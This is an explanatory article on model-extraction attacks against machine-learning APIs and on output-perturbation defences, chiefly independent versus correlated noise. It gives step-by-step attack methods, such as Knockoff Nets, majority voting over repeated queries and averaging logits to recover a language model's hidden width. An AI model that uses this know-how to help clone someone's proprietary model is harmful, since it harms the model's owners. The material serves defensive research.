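# Coordinated defences against model stealing, and why altering each answer separately can fall short

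## How models are stolen through their answers, and how altered answers are meant to stop it

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model's behaviour by querying it, without seeing inside it. Many companies let customers send inputs to a model through a programming interface (an API) and receive its answers, charging for each query. Each input and its answer form a labelled example that can be used to train another model. A customer who collects enough of these examples can train a clone that does roughly the same job, then stop paying or set up as a competitor.

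Copying a model through its answers can be cheap. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) reported in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* that commercial image classification cost about $1 to $10 per thousand queries. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) made a reasonable copy of a popular image-analysis service for about $30. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) studied text classifiers built on early language models such as BERT and the first GPT. They found that an attacker could reach accuracy similar to an undefended classifier's with only 5% as many queries as there were original training examples.

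Owners can try to detect such an attack or prevent it. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* and found that the most common defences were monitoring queries and altering outputs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still treats altering outputs as a main method of prevention. The defender changes each answer slightly, so that honest customers hardly notice but a model trained on thousands of such answers performs poorly. However, training combines the answers, so if the defender chooses each alteration without regard to the others, the alterations can average out or cancel, and the clone learns the original model anyway.

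### The attack, step by step

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and returns a probability for each class it knows. The list of these probabilities, which add up to 1, is called the posterior. With three species, it might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The hard label is only the name of the most probable class, here the first species.

Knockoff Nets, the attack of Orekondy and colleagues, is the standard case, and researchers still use it: *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs it as one of its two extraction attacks. The attacker knows neither the victim model's architecture nor its training data, nor even what the classes stand for. The attack goes like this:

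1. Choose inputs. The attacker takes a large pool of images, such as the 1.2 million of the ImageNet challenge, and draws from it at random. An adaptive variant learns which kinds of image to draw, favouring those on which the victim is confident, those that bring up neglected classes, and those on which the clone still disagrees with the victim.
2. Collect answers. The attacker sends each image to the victim and stores it with the posterior that comes back.
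3. Train the clone. The attacker picks any reasonably capable network, usually one that someone has already trained on ImageNet, and adjusts it until its posteriors match the stored ones.

The images need not resemble the victim's training data. Orekondy and colleagues drew images from ImageNet, whose categories covered 42% of the classes of a general object classifier, 1% of those of a bird classifier and none of those of a model that graded diabetic eye disease. They report that images from a different distribution still produce a clone that performs well, and that the clone can have a different architecture from the victim. Some later attacks generate their own inputs instead of drawing on a pool, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that they need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands.

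The training step needs a little mathematics, because the defences work on it. Write *y* for the victim's posterior on input *x* and *f(x)* for the clone's. The clone's error on this example is the cross-entropy loss,

H(y, f(x)) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log f(x)ᵢ,

which is smallest when the clone's posterior equals the victim's. If the victim returned (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the clone currently gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the loss is about 0.89, and a perfect match would bring it down to about 0.80. The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each adjustable number (parameter) in the clone. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the example, the step pushes the clone's raw score for the first class up and the other two down, in proportion to the gaps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

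Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, write the clone's training step as Σᵢ yᵢ ∇ log f(x)ᵢ. The gradient ∇ log f(x)ᵢ is the change in parameters that most quickly raises the clone's probability for class *i*, and the returned probability yᵢ is its weight. If the defender returns *y* + *δ* instead of *y*, the step changes by Σᵢ δᵢ ∇ log f(x)ᵢ. These changes accumulate over a training run, though not by simple addition, because the gradients shift as the clone learns. A defender who alters answers is in effect trying to control that accumulated change.

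### What a clone achieves against an undefended model

A clone's quality depends a good deal on the images the attacker uses as queries. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish a distribution-aware attacker, whose queries share their content with the victim's training data, from a knowledge-limited attacker, whose queries do not. They have both attackers use Knockoff Nets without the adaptive variant, reasoning that an owner might notice unusual query patterns.

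They tested three victims: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which sort small images into 10 and 100 classes, and CUB200, which identifies 200 species of bird. For the distribution-aware attacker they picked matching ImageNet classes by hand, which gave 183,763, 161,653 and 30,000 query images respectively. The knowledge-limited attacker queried the CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-100 images, the CIFAR-100 model with CIFAR-10 images, and the bird model with Caltech-256, a collection of general object photographs. With no defence in place, the accuracies on the victim's own test set were these:

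| Task | Victim | Distribution-aware clone | Knowledge-limited clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| CUB200 | 81.4% | 59.7% | 58.7% |

On the easy task, even the attacker with the wrong images loses only about four points. On CIFAR-100, having the right images adds nine points. On the birds, both clones fall more than 20 points short and having the right images adds almost nothing, possibly because 30,000 images are too few for 200 similar species. These 2022 results are the baseline for judging the defences tested on the same tasks, but they come from modest image networks and are weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do to a large current model.

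### Defences that treat answers one at a time

The simplest defence is truncation, in which the owner returns only the hard label or the few largest probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2022 that the OpenAI API and AI21 Studio, two commercial language-model services, returned 2% and 0.03% of the available probabilities, respectively. Truncation slows an attacker down. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues needed 300 samples with the full set of probabilities to train a clone that agreed with the victim on 97% of test inputs. With hard labels alone, they needed 19,200 samples to reach 96%. But truncation also withholds the same information from honest users.

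Another defence is to return the posterior with random noise added. Mazeika and colleagues use a baseline that mixes the true posterior with one that puts all its weight on a randomly chosen wrong class. Lee and colleagues tried uniform noise and got erratic results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it ruined the clone. On MNIST, the clone agreed with the original model 38 percentage points more often than the noised service did, so the noise made the service worse for paying customers but did little to stop the theft.

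Reverse Sigmoid, also known as Deceptive Perturbation, is the method Lee and colleagues propose instead. It replaces each probability *yⱼ* by

ŷⱼ = α (yⱼ − β (s(γ s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½)),

where *s* is the S-shaped sigmoid function, β sets the strength of the alteration, γ its steepness, and α rescales the list so that it sums to 1. High probabilities come down and low ones go up, usually without changing which class is on top. Two different original values can also land on the same altered value, so the attacker cannot simply run the formula backwards. On CIFAR-10 the service's accuracy slipped from 75% to 73% while the clone managed 36%.

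That figure applies to an attacker who trains on the altered probabilities as they are. When the attacker used only the top label, the clone's agreement with the victim was 0.78, compared with 0.82 with no defence, both after 19,200 queries. Lee and colleagues accept this as the limit for any defence that preserves the top label. On CIFAR-10, the defence therefore makes the attacker use four times as many queries, 19,200 instead of 4,800, to reach the same agreement.

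Adaptive Misinformation, introduced by Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, alters only the answers to suspicious queries. It relies on a classifier usually being more confident on inputs like those it trained on than on others. When the largest probability in the posterior is high, the user gets the true answer. As that probability falls, the answer comes increasingly from a second network trained to be wrong. On a dataset of flowers, this reduced the clone's accuracy to 14.3% while the service's stayed at about 91%. The defence assumes that the attacker's queries look unfamiliar, which is reasonable for a knowledge-limited attacker but not for a distribution-aware one.

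### Measuring what honest users lose

Any defence can stop theft if it is allowed to return useless answers, so a result about clones means little unless the loss of utility is reported with it. The natural measure of that loss is added classification error, the extra share of test inputs on which the defended service gives the wrong top label. This measure does not capture changes to the probabilities that leave the top label the same. For example, flattening the posterior (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) to (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) adds no error, but the user can no longer tell how far to trust the answer.

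Mazeika and colleagues point out that a defender can game the error measure in this way. They therefore also report L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to a posterior's entries, which runs from 0 to 2. The flattening above has an L1 distance of 0.56 + 0.27 + 0.29 = 1.12, and they treat anything over 1.0 as untenable. But a small change can still reverse the answer, as when (0.51, 0.49) becomes (0.49, 0.51), an L1 distance of only 0.04. They also average L1 distance over the attacker's queries, while they measure added error on the test set. For a defence like Adaptive Misinformation, which tries to leave honest queries alone, the L1 figure therefore probably overstates how much the defence alters honest users' answers.

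How much Reverse Sigmoid seems to degrade a service's answers depends on the measure. In the MNIST results of Lee and colleagues, the service's accuracy is 99% with or without the defence. But the altered posteriors differ from the true ones by 0.17 per class on average, which over ten classes makes an L1 distance of about 1.7, close to the maximum of 2. (That column needs some caution, because its CIFAR-10 entry of 0.48 per class would make a distance of 4.8, which is impossible for two probability lists.) When Mazeika and colleagues held Reverse Sigmoid to an L1 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the distribution-aware clone's error was 9.3%, against 9.0% with no defence. Most of the protection seems to have come from destroying information in the posteriors that the error rate does not measure.

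Wang and colleagues work mostly with models that return a number instead of a list of probabilities. They measure how much a defence harms honest users by its utility loss, which is the average discrepancy between the true and returned answers to an honest user's queries. In most of their analysis, the discrepancy is the squared difference. They compare defences only at the same utility loss, and the better defence is the one that leaves the attacker with the worse clone.

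### What makes a defence coordinated

Two defences can alter honest users' answers by the same amount but differ greatly in how much they harm a clone. Suppose a model returns numbers and an attacker asks about two nearly identical inputs. One defender adds 0.1 to the first answer and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Another adds 0.1 to both. Every answer is off by 0.1 in either case, but an attacker who averages the pair recovers the true answer from the first defender and is still off by 0.1 with the second.

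A coordinated defence alters a model's answers in ways designed for their combined effect on an attacker who pools many of them. A per-query perturbation is a change to one answer, chosen without regard to how it will combine with changes to the others.

Coordination in this sense does not require memory. Wang and colleagues let the alteration of the *i*-th answer depend on every query so far, eᵢ = M(X₁, …, Xᵢ), but the defender need not use the history. One of the defences they analyse adds the same constant to every answer. It keeps no record of past queries and ignores the current one, yet the alteration does not average out, because the attacker learns the sum of the true function and the constant. Independent noise of the same average size does average out. A fixed rule applied to each query separately can therefore be coordinated, as long as it shifts every answer in the same direction.

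The distinction is not entirely sharp. Reverse Sigmoid is also a fixed rule, and its distortions are systematic enough that a clone trained on them learns the distorted posteriors. However, it is designed to raise the loss on each answer separately. Most gradient-based poisoning also treats answers separately, choosing for each one the alteration that most disturbs the clone's next training step. Mazeika and colleagues observe that two such disturbances may point in opposite directions and cancel out.

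Coordination can take four forms:

- A shared direction. The defender chooses in advance one direction in which to push the clone's parameters, and alters every answer so as to push that way. The direction that Mazeika and colleagues choose is the same for every query and does not depend on earlier ones, although their full defence does collect the attacker's queries, in order to train a surrogate network, the defender's stand-in for the unknown clone.
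- Correlated noise. The alterations are random, but the noise in one answer depends statistically on the noise in others, so that pooling answers removes less of it. Wang and colleagues work out how much less.
- Memory. The defender stores a record of earlier queries and lets the next answer depend on it, which makes the defence stateful.
- Shared randomness across accounts. The defender draws the answers for different accounts from linked random numbers. Each account's answers look normal alone, but an attacker who pools several accounts gets dependent samples where independent ones would have been more useful.

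## Why independent noise averages out

How much an attacker gains by pooling answers depends on how strongly the alterations are correlated, and one formula gives the amount.

### The variance of an average

Suppose the true answer to a query is a number *f*, and the defender returns *n* altered answers, *f* + e₁, …, *f* + eₙ. Each alteration eᵢ has mean zero and standard deviation *s*, which measures its typical size. Any two alterations have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The attacker averages the *n* answers, and the error of the average is (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

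The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the ordered pairs. Here there are *n* variances of s² each and n(n−1) ordered pairs with covariance rs² each. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by n², which gives

Var(average) = (ns² + n(n−1)rs²)/n² = s²(1 + (n−1)r)/n.

With *r* = 0, this is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the attacker collects more answers. With *r* = 1, it is s² however many answers the attacker collects. For a fixed *r* in between, it falls towards rs² but never below it.

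Suppose the true value is 0.80 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single answer could easily be 0.65 or 0.95. The average of 100 independent answers has a variance of 0.04/100 = 0.0004 and a standard error of 0.02, so it will usually fall between roughly 0.76 and 0.84. Suppose instead that the defender tosses a coin once to choose between +0.2 and −0.2, gets +0.2, and adds it to every answer. The average is then 1.00, no matter how many answers the attacker collects. An honest user who asks once faces the same typical error under either defence.

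Even a little correlation limits the attacker a good deal. With *r* = 0.1, 100 answers leave a standard error of 0.066, about the same as nine independent answers, and more answers can't bring it below 0.063. If the correlation instead fades slowly as queries get further apart, the error goes to zero, but more slowly than with independent noise. Negatively correlated noise protects the defender less than independent noise does. In the earlier example of adding 0.1 to one answer and subtracting it from its twin, *n* = 2 and *r* = −1, so the variance of the average is zero.

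### Asking the same question many times

If a service returns only labels, the attacker can take a vote instead of an average. Suppose a two-class service flips each label independently 20% of the time. The attacker sends the same input 11 times and keeps the commoner label, which is wrong only if six or more of the answers were flips. The chance of that is

Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) 0.2ᵏ 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.012,

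where C(11, k) counts the ways of choosing which *k* answers are wrong. Eleven queries therefore cut the error from 20% to 1.2%. With flips at 40%, the same vote is still wrong about a quarter of the time, so the attacker needs more votes, though no new method.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, turned this into a general argument against randomised labels. In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. They observe that any active-learning algorithm that can make up its own inputs is also a model-stealing attack. The number of labels the algorithm needs is the number of queries the attacker must make.

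Suppose such an algorithm needs *q* clean labels to get acceptably close to the victim, and succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. Let ρ be the highest probability, over all inputs, that the defended service returns the wrong label. If ρ is below one half, the attacker can proceed as follows:

1. Let the algorithm choose its next input as usual.
2. Send that input *m* times and take the majority label.
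3. Give the algorithm that label as if it were the clean answer, and repeat.

A standard bound on sums of independent variables puts the chance that one vote goes wrong at no more than exp(−m(½ − ρ)²/2). Choosing

m = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ)

makes this δ/q. The chance that any of the *q* votes goes wrong is then at most δ, and the whole attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The price is *m* times as many queries, and *m* grows only with the logarithm of *q*.

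For *q* = 900, δ = 0.05 and a 20% flip rate, the formula gives about 218 repeats of each query, or 196,000 queries in all. This overstates how many queries an attacker needs, since a tighter form of the same bound gives only 45 repeats, or about 40,500 queries.

A defender who flips labels at a constant rate therefore has no good rate to choose. If the rate is below one half, the attacker can remove the flips by majority vote, and if it is one half or above, a two-class service is no more accurate than a coin toss. More classes make the attacker's task even easier, because if the wrong answers are spread over many classes, the right answer can be the most common even when most answers are wrong.

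Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the argument on linear classifiers, which split the inputs with a flat boundary. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 input features, an attacker needed 900 queries when there was no defence, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. When the service flipped 40% of its labels, the attacker needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65, to reach the same precision. The attack on the noisy service used a different algorithm, designed for noisy labels, so the fortyfold increase is not purely the effect of the noise. The defence added $3.56 to the cost of theft, but it also made the service close to worthless, because 40% of its answers were wrong.

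More recent work also finds that randomly flipping labels does little to stop model stealing. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested attacks on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. The service under attack returned only labels and flipped 10% of them, and the paper's own attack remained the most successful of those compared.

Repeating queries also works against language models, at least for one kind of theft. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants to learn the width, *H*, of a model's internal representation without training a clone. The model computes its raw scores for the next word (the logits) by multiplying a hidden list of *H* numbers by a fixed matrix. Every list of scores therefore lies in a space of *H* dimensions, and an attacker who collects enough of them can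 count the dimensions. Adding independent noise to the scores hides the count, but the attacker can send each prompt *k* times and average the results. In the paper's tests, independent noise stopped protecting the model at around *k* = 40. When a secret function computed the noise from the model's internal state, the noise was identical each time a prompt was repeated, and it still protected the model beyond *k* = 50.

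If the defender makes the noise a fixed function of the input, or stores the first answer and returns it again, an attacker gains nothing by repeating the same query. This does not necessarily help against an attacker who pools the answers to different inputs, as training a clone does.

### Similar inputs can replace repeats

A smooth function takes nearly the same value at nearby inputs, so an answer about one input is also evidence about its neighbours. The simplest learner that uses this, *k*-nearest neighbours, predicts the value at an input *x* by averaging the answers to the *k* queries closest to *x*. If the noise on those answers is independent, it averages out just as it would if *x* were queried *k* times. The neighbours' true values differ slightly from the value at *x*, which adds a small error that repeating the query at *x* would avoid.

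The balance between these two errors determines how fast an attacker can learn. Some symbols are needed:

- *n* is the number of queries, spread at random over the inputs.
- *d* is the number of input features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1.
- *U* is the variance of the noise, which is also the utility loss when honest users care about squared error.
- *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the model is. Two inputs at distance *t* have answers that differ by at most a constant times tᵃ, so *a* = 1 means that the answer changes at a limited rate.

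The variance formula puts the noise left after averaging *k* independent answers at U/k. The *k* nearest of *n* scattered queries lie within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d), so their true values differ from the one at *x* by about (k/n)^(a/d), or (k/n)^(2a/d) when squared. Raising *k* shrinks the first error and increases the second. The two are equal when *k* is about U^(d/(d+2a)) × n^(2a/(d+2a)), and the squared error is then about

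(U/n)^(2a/(d+2a)).

Without noise there is nothing to average away, so the attacker uses only the single nearest answer (*k* = 1), and the squared error is about n^(−2a/d).

Other learners pool answers over much longer distances. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give an example in an attack on a defence that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had proposed for linear classifiers. The defence answers each query with a new classifier, drawn at random from a distribution centred on the true one. Far from the boundary, nearly all the draws give the same label, but close to it the label is almost random. The cleverest attacks concentrate their queries near the boundary, where voting fails, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the defence stopped these attacks.

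They then defeated the input-dependent noise with a cruder attack. The attacker sends random inputs of length 1, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results. By symmetry, the components at right angles to the true classifier's direction cancel, leaving a vector that points along that direction. The attacker doesn't need to repeat any input. About 10,000 queries or fewer brought the error in direction down to roughly 0.1, and about 10 million brought it to 0.001. Making the amount of noise depend on the input considerably increased the number of queries needed, but the noise was still drawn afresh for each answer, so it still averaged out.

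### What the Model Privacy framework proves

Wang and colleagues place calculations of this kind in a framework they call Model Privacy. Against a defence *M*, the attacker picks a query strategy *Q* and a learning algorithm *T*, tries to copy the true model f\* from *n* answers, and ends up with a clone f̂ₙ. The defence's privacy level is

PLₙ(M) = inf over Q, T of [ sup over f\* of E ℓ(f\*, f̂ₙ) ],

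where ℓ measures the distance between clone and original. For each attack, take the model it copies worst. Then take the attack for which that worst case is smallest. The result is the error that the best allowed attacker can guarantee not to exceed, whatever the model, so a higher privacy level is better for the defender.

Most of the results below assume that the attacker and honest users draw their queries independently from the same distribution, that this distribution covers every part of the input range, and that the attacker sends all its queries in one batch. The loss is squared error, except for classifiers. The rates describe how the error scales and leave out constant factors.

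| Model to copy | No defence | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function with *d* coefficients | exact copy from *d* answers | about 1/n |
| Smooth function of *d* features | n^(−2a/d) | (U/n)^(2a/(d+2a)) |
| Linear classifier returning labels | 1/n | 1/n, for flips below one half |

The linear function is the easiest to steal. Each clean answer gives one equation in *d* unknown coefficients, so *d* suitable queries determine them all. With independent noise, the attacker instead fits the function by least squares, and the squared error after *n* answers is about *dU*/*n*. For ten coefficients and *U* = 0.04, reducing that error to 0.0001 takes about 4,000 noisy answers, whereas 10 clean ones would give a perfect copy.

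For smooth functions, Wang and colleagues first prove the rates for an attacker who uses nearest neighbours. They then show that no other learning algorithm improves the rate under independent noise. A better choice of queries does not improve it either when the noise variance is above about n^(−2a/d), the error the attacker would have with no defence. Without noise, no other algorithm improves the rate if the queries are fixed in advance.

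With *a* = 1, *d* = 2, *U* = 0.04 and *n* = 10,000, the undefended rate is 10,000⁻¹ = 0.0001. Under independent noise it is (0.04/10,000)^(1/2) = 0.002, and the best number of neighbours to average is about 20. If we take square roots and ignore constants, the clone is typically off by 0.01 without the defence and by 0.045 with it. The answers honest users receive are typically off by 0.2, so the clone is several times closer to the true model than those answers are. Lee and colleagues saw the same effect when they added uniform noise on MNIST.

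Independent label flips do not change how fast a stolen classifier's error falls as the number of queries grows. The reason is easiest to see with one input feature, where the classifier is just a threshold. Among *n* random queries, the nearest ones on either side of the threshold are about 1/n apart, and clean labels locate it to within that gap. When labels are flipped at a rate *p*, the attacker picks the threshold that agrees with the most labels. A threshold *m* queries away from the true one loses about m(1−2p) agreements on average, while chance moves the count by about √m. The average loss exceeds the chance variation once *m* is above roughly 1/(1−2p)², which is about 3 for flips at 20% and 25 for flips at 40%. This number does not depend on *n*, so the error is still proportional to 1/n, but flips increase the constant by the same factor of 1/(1−2p)² as in the voting argument.

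These rates also assume random queries, which understates what an attacker can do against a classifier. An attacker who chooses each input after seeing earlier labels can close in on the boundary by something like binary search. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimate that reaching an error of ε this way takes around *d* log(1/ε) queries, far fewer than with random queries.

For deep networks, the theory explains the mechanism better than it predicts the clone's error. A CIFAR-10 image has *d* = 3,072 input values, and with *d* that large, n^(−2a/d) barely falls however many queries the attacker sends. Yet the clones that Mazeika and colleagues trained came close to the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Real images and real classifiers have far more structure than the theory assumes, and neural networks exploit it.

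Experiments by Wang and colleagues give some evidence that the mechanism carries over. They first simulated a service that computes a quadratic function and an attacker who fits polynomials to between 20 and 500 of its answers. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough to copy the function perfectly. Adding independent noise about as strong as the signal improved protection only slightly.

A more realistic test used a language-model classifier that detects toxic comments. The attacker trained a small network on top of a ready-made sentence encoder, using 1,000 to 5,000 queries. The defender's version of independent noise was to shuffle the class probabilities in a random share of its answers. The attacker still built a good clone, about as efficiently as with no defence. The test covers only one task with two classes, and the results are averages over ten runs, but the clone was a neural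 network and did not rely on repeated queries.

### What independent noise still costs the attacker

Under all of these results, the attacker still needs more queries when the defender adds noise. For smooth functions, reaching a squared error of ε takes about ε^(−d/2a) queries without a defence and about *U* × ε^(−(d+2a)/2a) with independent noise, which is *U*/ε times as many. The increase arises because the attacker needs *U*/ε independent answers to average a variance of *U* down to ε, and must do this in every neighbourhood of the input space.

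In the example above, an undefended attacker reaches an error of 0.0001 with 10,000 queries. Noise with *U* = 0.04 multiplies the number of queries needed by 400, to 4 million. At the $1 to $10 per thousand queries that Lee and colleagues reported for image classification, the cost rises from between $10 and $100 to between $4,000 and $40,000. An attacker with a small budget might give up, and an owner who limits or monitors queries has many more chances to notice the attempt. An attacker who accepts a rougher copy, with an error of 0.002, pays much less, and the noise multiplies the number of queries by only 20.

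The attacker can also collect and label examples without querying the victim, but those examples contain noise of their own. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with no defence, querying takes far fewer examples than collecting data this way, which makes theft attractive. But their rates imply that if the defender adds independent noise as strong as the noise in natural data, the two routes need about the same number of examples. Stealing then saves money only if a query costs less than a labelled example. In their toxic-comment test, Wang and colleagues assumed one cent for each. At that price, noise this strong would remove most of the reason to steal, but honest customers would be buying answers no more reliable than the raw data.

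## Noise that is correlated across answers

Independent noise averages out, so Wang and colleagues (*Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, April 2026) also analyse defences that correlate the noise across answers. These defences all have the same utility loss, *U*.

### Adding the same constant to every answer

The simplest of these defences is Constant Noising, the constant offset described earlier. The offset is either +√*U* or −√*U*, so every answer has a squared error of *U*. Wang and colleagues prove that, against an attacker who uses nearest neighbours, the privacy level is about *U* however many queries the attacker sends. In the earlier example with two features, *U* = 0.04 and 10,000 queries, the clone's squared error is about 0.04, compared with 0.002 under independent noise and 0.0001 with no defence.

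They also prove that no defence with the same utility loss can beat this one against nearest neighbours by more than a constant factor. The attacker can always set *k* = 1 and copy the closest answer. The alteration in that answer has a mean square of about *U*, so the clone is roughly as wrong as the answers that honest customers receive. A defender can therefore make a nearest-neighbour clone about as inaccurate as the altered service, but not much worse.

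The proof covers only nearest neighbours, but a constant offset causes the same difficulty for any learner if the attacker has no true values from another source. If the service returns 0.6 and the offset is 0.2 in an unknown direction, the true value is either 0.4 or 0.8, and the attacker cannot find out which by sending more queries.

Squared error also misses some effects of this defence. Adding a constant leaves the differences between answers intact, so a clone that learns the shifted function still ranks inputs correctly, and a thief can still use it to sort comments from least to most toxic. But some honest customers lose more than the utility loss *U* suggests, because *U* is calculated from the error in each answer separately. A customer who wants the average toxicity of 10,000 comments would get it to within about 0.002 under independent noise, but would be off by 0.2 under the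 constant.

### Long-range dependent noise

A defender can also add random noise whose correlation fades slowly along the sequence of answers, a choice between independent noise and a constant. For example, the alterations to answers *i* and *j* might have a correlation of about |i − j|^(−g), with *g* between 0 and 1. With *g* = 0.3, the correlation is 0.5 for answers 10 places apart, 0.25 for answers 100 places apart and still 0.06 for answers 10,000 places apart. Statisticians call such noise long-range dependent. *Wavelet regression in random design with heteroscedastic dependent errors* (2009) notes that the noise comes to resemble weakly dependent noise as *g* approaches 1.

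Averaged over all pairs of *n* answers, the correlation is about n^(−g), so by the variance formula the average of the alterations has a variance of about U n^(−g), compared with U/n for independent noise. With *U* = 0.04, *g* = 0.3 and *n* = 10,000, these variances are about 0.0025 and 0.000004.

Wang and colleagues prove that this is also the amount by which correlation raises the clone's error. When *U* is larger than about n^(−2a/d), the squared error of the best attacker who sends random queries in a batch is about

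(U/n)^(2a/(d+2a)) + U n^(−g).

The first term is the squared error under independent noise. For two features and *a* = 1, the total is 0.002 + 0.0025 = 0.0045, so the clone is typically off by 0.067 instead of 0.045. The relative gap widens as the attacker sends more queries. At a million queries, the two terms are about 0.0002 and 0.0006, so correlation roughly quadruples the squared error. Ignoring constant factors, an attacker who wants a squared error of 0.0001 needs about 600 million queries, compared with 4 million under independent noise. At $1 to $10 per thousand queries, 600 million would cost $600,000 to $6 million.

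The added term comes from the overall level of the function. The attacker's queries arrive in random order, so the nearest neighbours of any input *x* are typically thousands of places apart in the sequence. The noise in their answers has a correlation of only about n^(−g). Averaging the answers removes most of this noise and leaves a small remainder that is nearly the same at every *x*. The clone therefore learns the shape of the function about as fast as it would under independent noise, but learns its level more slowly.

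A general result from statistics has the same form. When inputs are random and the noise has long memory, the best achievable error is the sum of the error under independent noise and the error in estimating the function's mean. *Adaptive estimation for the nonparametric bivariate additive model in random design* (2022) credits this result to Yang (2001) and studies functions made up of a constant and one component for each of two inputs. For these functions, long memory can slow down estimation of the whole function, but not of the components. Long-range noise added in order of arrival therefore works like a constant offset, but a weaker one, and a thief who cares only about rankings again loses little.

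The advantage of correlated noise over independent noise also shrinks as the number of features grows. The added term eventually dominates only if *g* is below 2a/(d+2a). For *a* = 1, this threshold is 0.5 with two features, 0.17 with ten, and 0.00065 with the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image. At *g* = 0.00065, the alterations to the first and the ten-thousandth answers have a correlation of 0.994, so the defender is adding nearly the same amount to every answer.

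### Answering in batches

A defender who sees all the queries before answering any of them can correlate the noise in a way that does more damage. For a model with one input feature, for example, the defender can sort the queries by input value and apply the long-range noise to the answers in that order. The alterations to the answers are then strongly correlated for inputs that are close together.

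Averaging the answers of *k* neighbours then reduces the variance of the noise only to about U k^(−g), instead of U/k. The noise that remains looks like slow bumps in the function, which the attacker cannot easily tell from real ones. Balancing it against the differences between the neighbours' true values, (k/n)^(2a), gives a squared error of about

U^(2a/(2a+g)) × n^(−2ag/(2a+g)).

For evenly spaced queries and a fixed *U*, Wang and colleagues take this rate in *n* from earlier work, including a 1990 paper by Hall and Hart. With one feature, *a* = 1, *U* = 0.04, *g* = 0.3 and *n* = 10,000, the three kinds of noise compare as follows, ignoring constant factors:

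| Noise added to the answers | Clone's squared error |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00025 |
| Long-range, in order of arrival | 0.0028 |
| Long-range, in order of input value | 0.0055 |

Sorting doubles the clone's error in this example. It also distorts the shape of the function, so the clone will get some rankings wrong. But a service that must answer each query before the next one arrives can add correlated noise only in order of arrival, and the attacker can weaken this defence by sending the inputs in random order. The rate also applies only to one feature. With several features, no single order keeps all neighbouring inputs together.

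An attacker who knows about the correlation can allow for it when deciding how detailed a model to fit. *Choosing the penalty in nonparametric regression* (2026) gives a rule for doing this under long-range noise, in which the penalty for a model of size *m* grows as (*m*/*n*)^*g*. With *m* = 10, *n* = 10,000 and *g* = 0.3, that factor is 0.13, whereas *m*/*n* is 0.001. The heavier penalty helps the attacker avoid fitting the noise, but it also favours a cruder clone.

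### Order Disguise

A defender who knows how the attacker will train the clone can choose alterations that exploit the training method. Wang and colleagues work this out for an attacker who fits polynomials. The model takes one input *x* and computes a polynomial whose degree *p* is unknown to the attacker. The attacker fits a polynomial of every degree up to a maximum, adds a penalty that grows with the degree to each one's mean squared error on the answers, and picks the polynomial with the smallest total. The penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the data with an unnecessarily complicated curve.

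Their defence, Order Disguise, makes the attacker overfit anyway. It takes the whole batch of queries and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a target degree *k*, no lower than the true degree *p* and below the attacker's maximum.
2. Raise every query to the power *k*. Call the resulting list of *n* numbers e₁.
3. Compute e₂, the part of e₁ that no polynomial of lower degree can fit at these queries.
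4. Scale e₁ and e₂ to the same length and add them together.
5. Scale the sum until its mean square over the *n* queries is exactly *U*, and add it to the true answers.

Both lists are values of polynomials of degree *k*, so the altered answers lie exactly on a polynomial of degree *k*. The e₂ part makes every polynomial of lower degree fit noticeably worse. If *U* is large enough for this difference in fit to outweigh the penalty, the attacker picks degree *k* and learns the true function plus the misleading polynomial. The e₁ part makes the misleading polynomial grow quickly for large inputs.

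Suppose the true function is a straight line, the attacker queries it at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the defender chooses *k* = 2 and *U* = 0.04. The alterations are 0.30, −0.02, −0.13, −0.02 and 0.30. They all lie on the curve −0.13 + 0.108x², so a quadratic fits the altered answers perfectly and a straight line does not. An attacker who chooses the quadratic gets a clone that is off by 0.84 at *x* = 3 and 1.60 at *x* = 4, although the typical alteration was 0.2.

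The clone's average error can therefore exceed the utility loss *U*, which Constant Noising cannot achieve. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error is at least of order *k^b* × *U*, where *b* depends on how the inputs are distributed. For normally distributed inputs, *b* can be 2 and *k* can be 4 ln *n*, so the ratio of error to utility loss grows without limit as the number of queries *n* increases.

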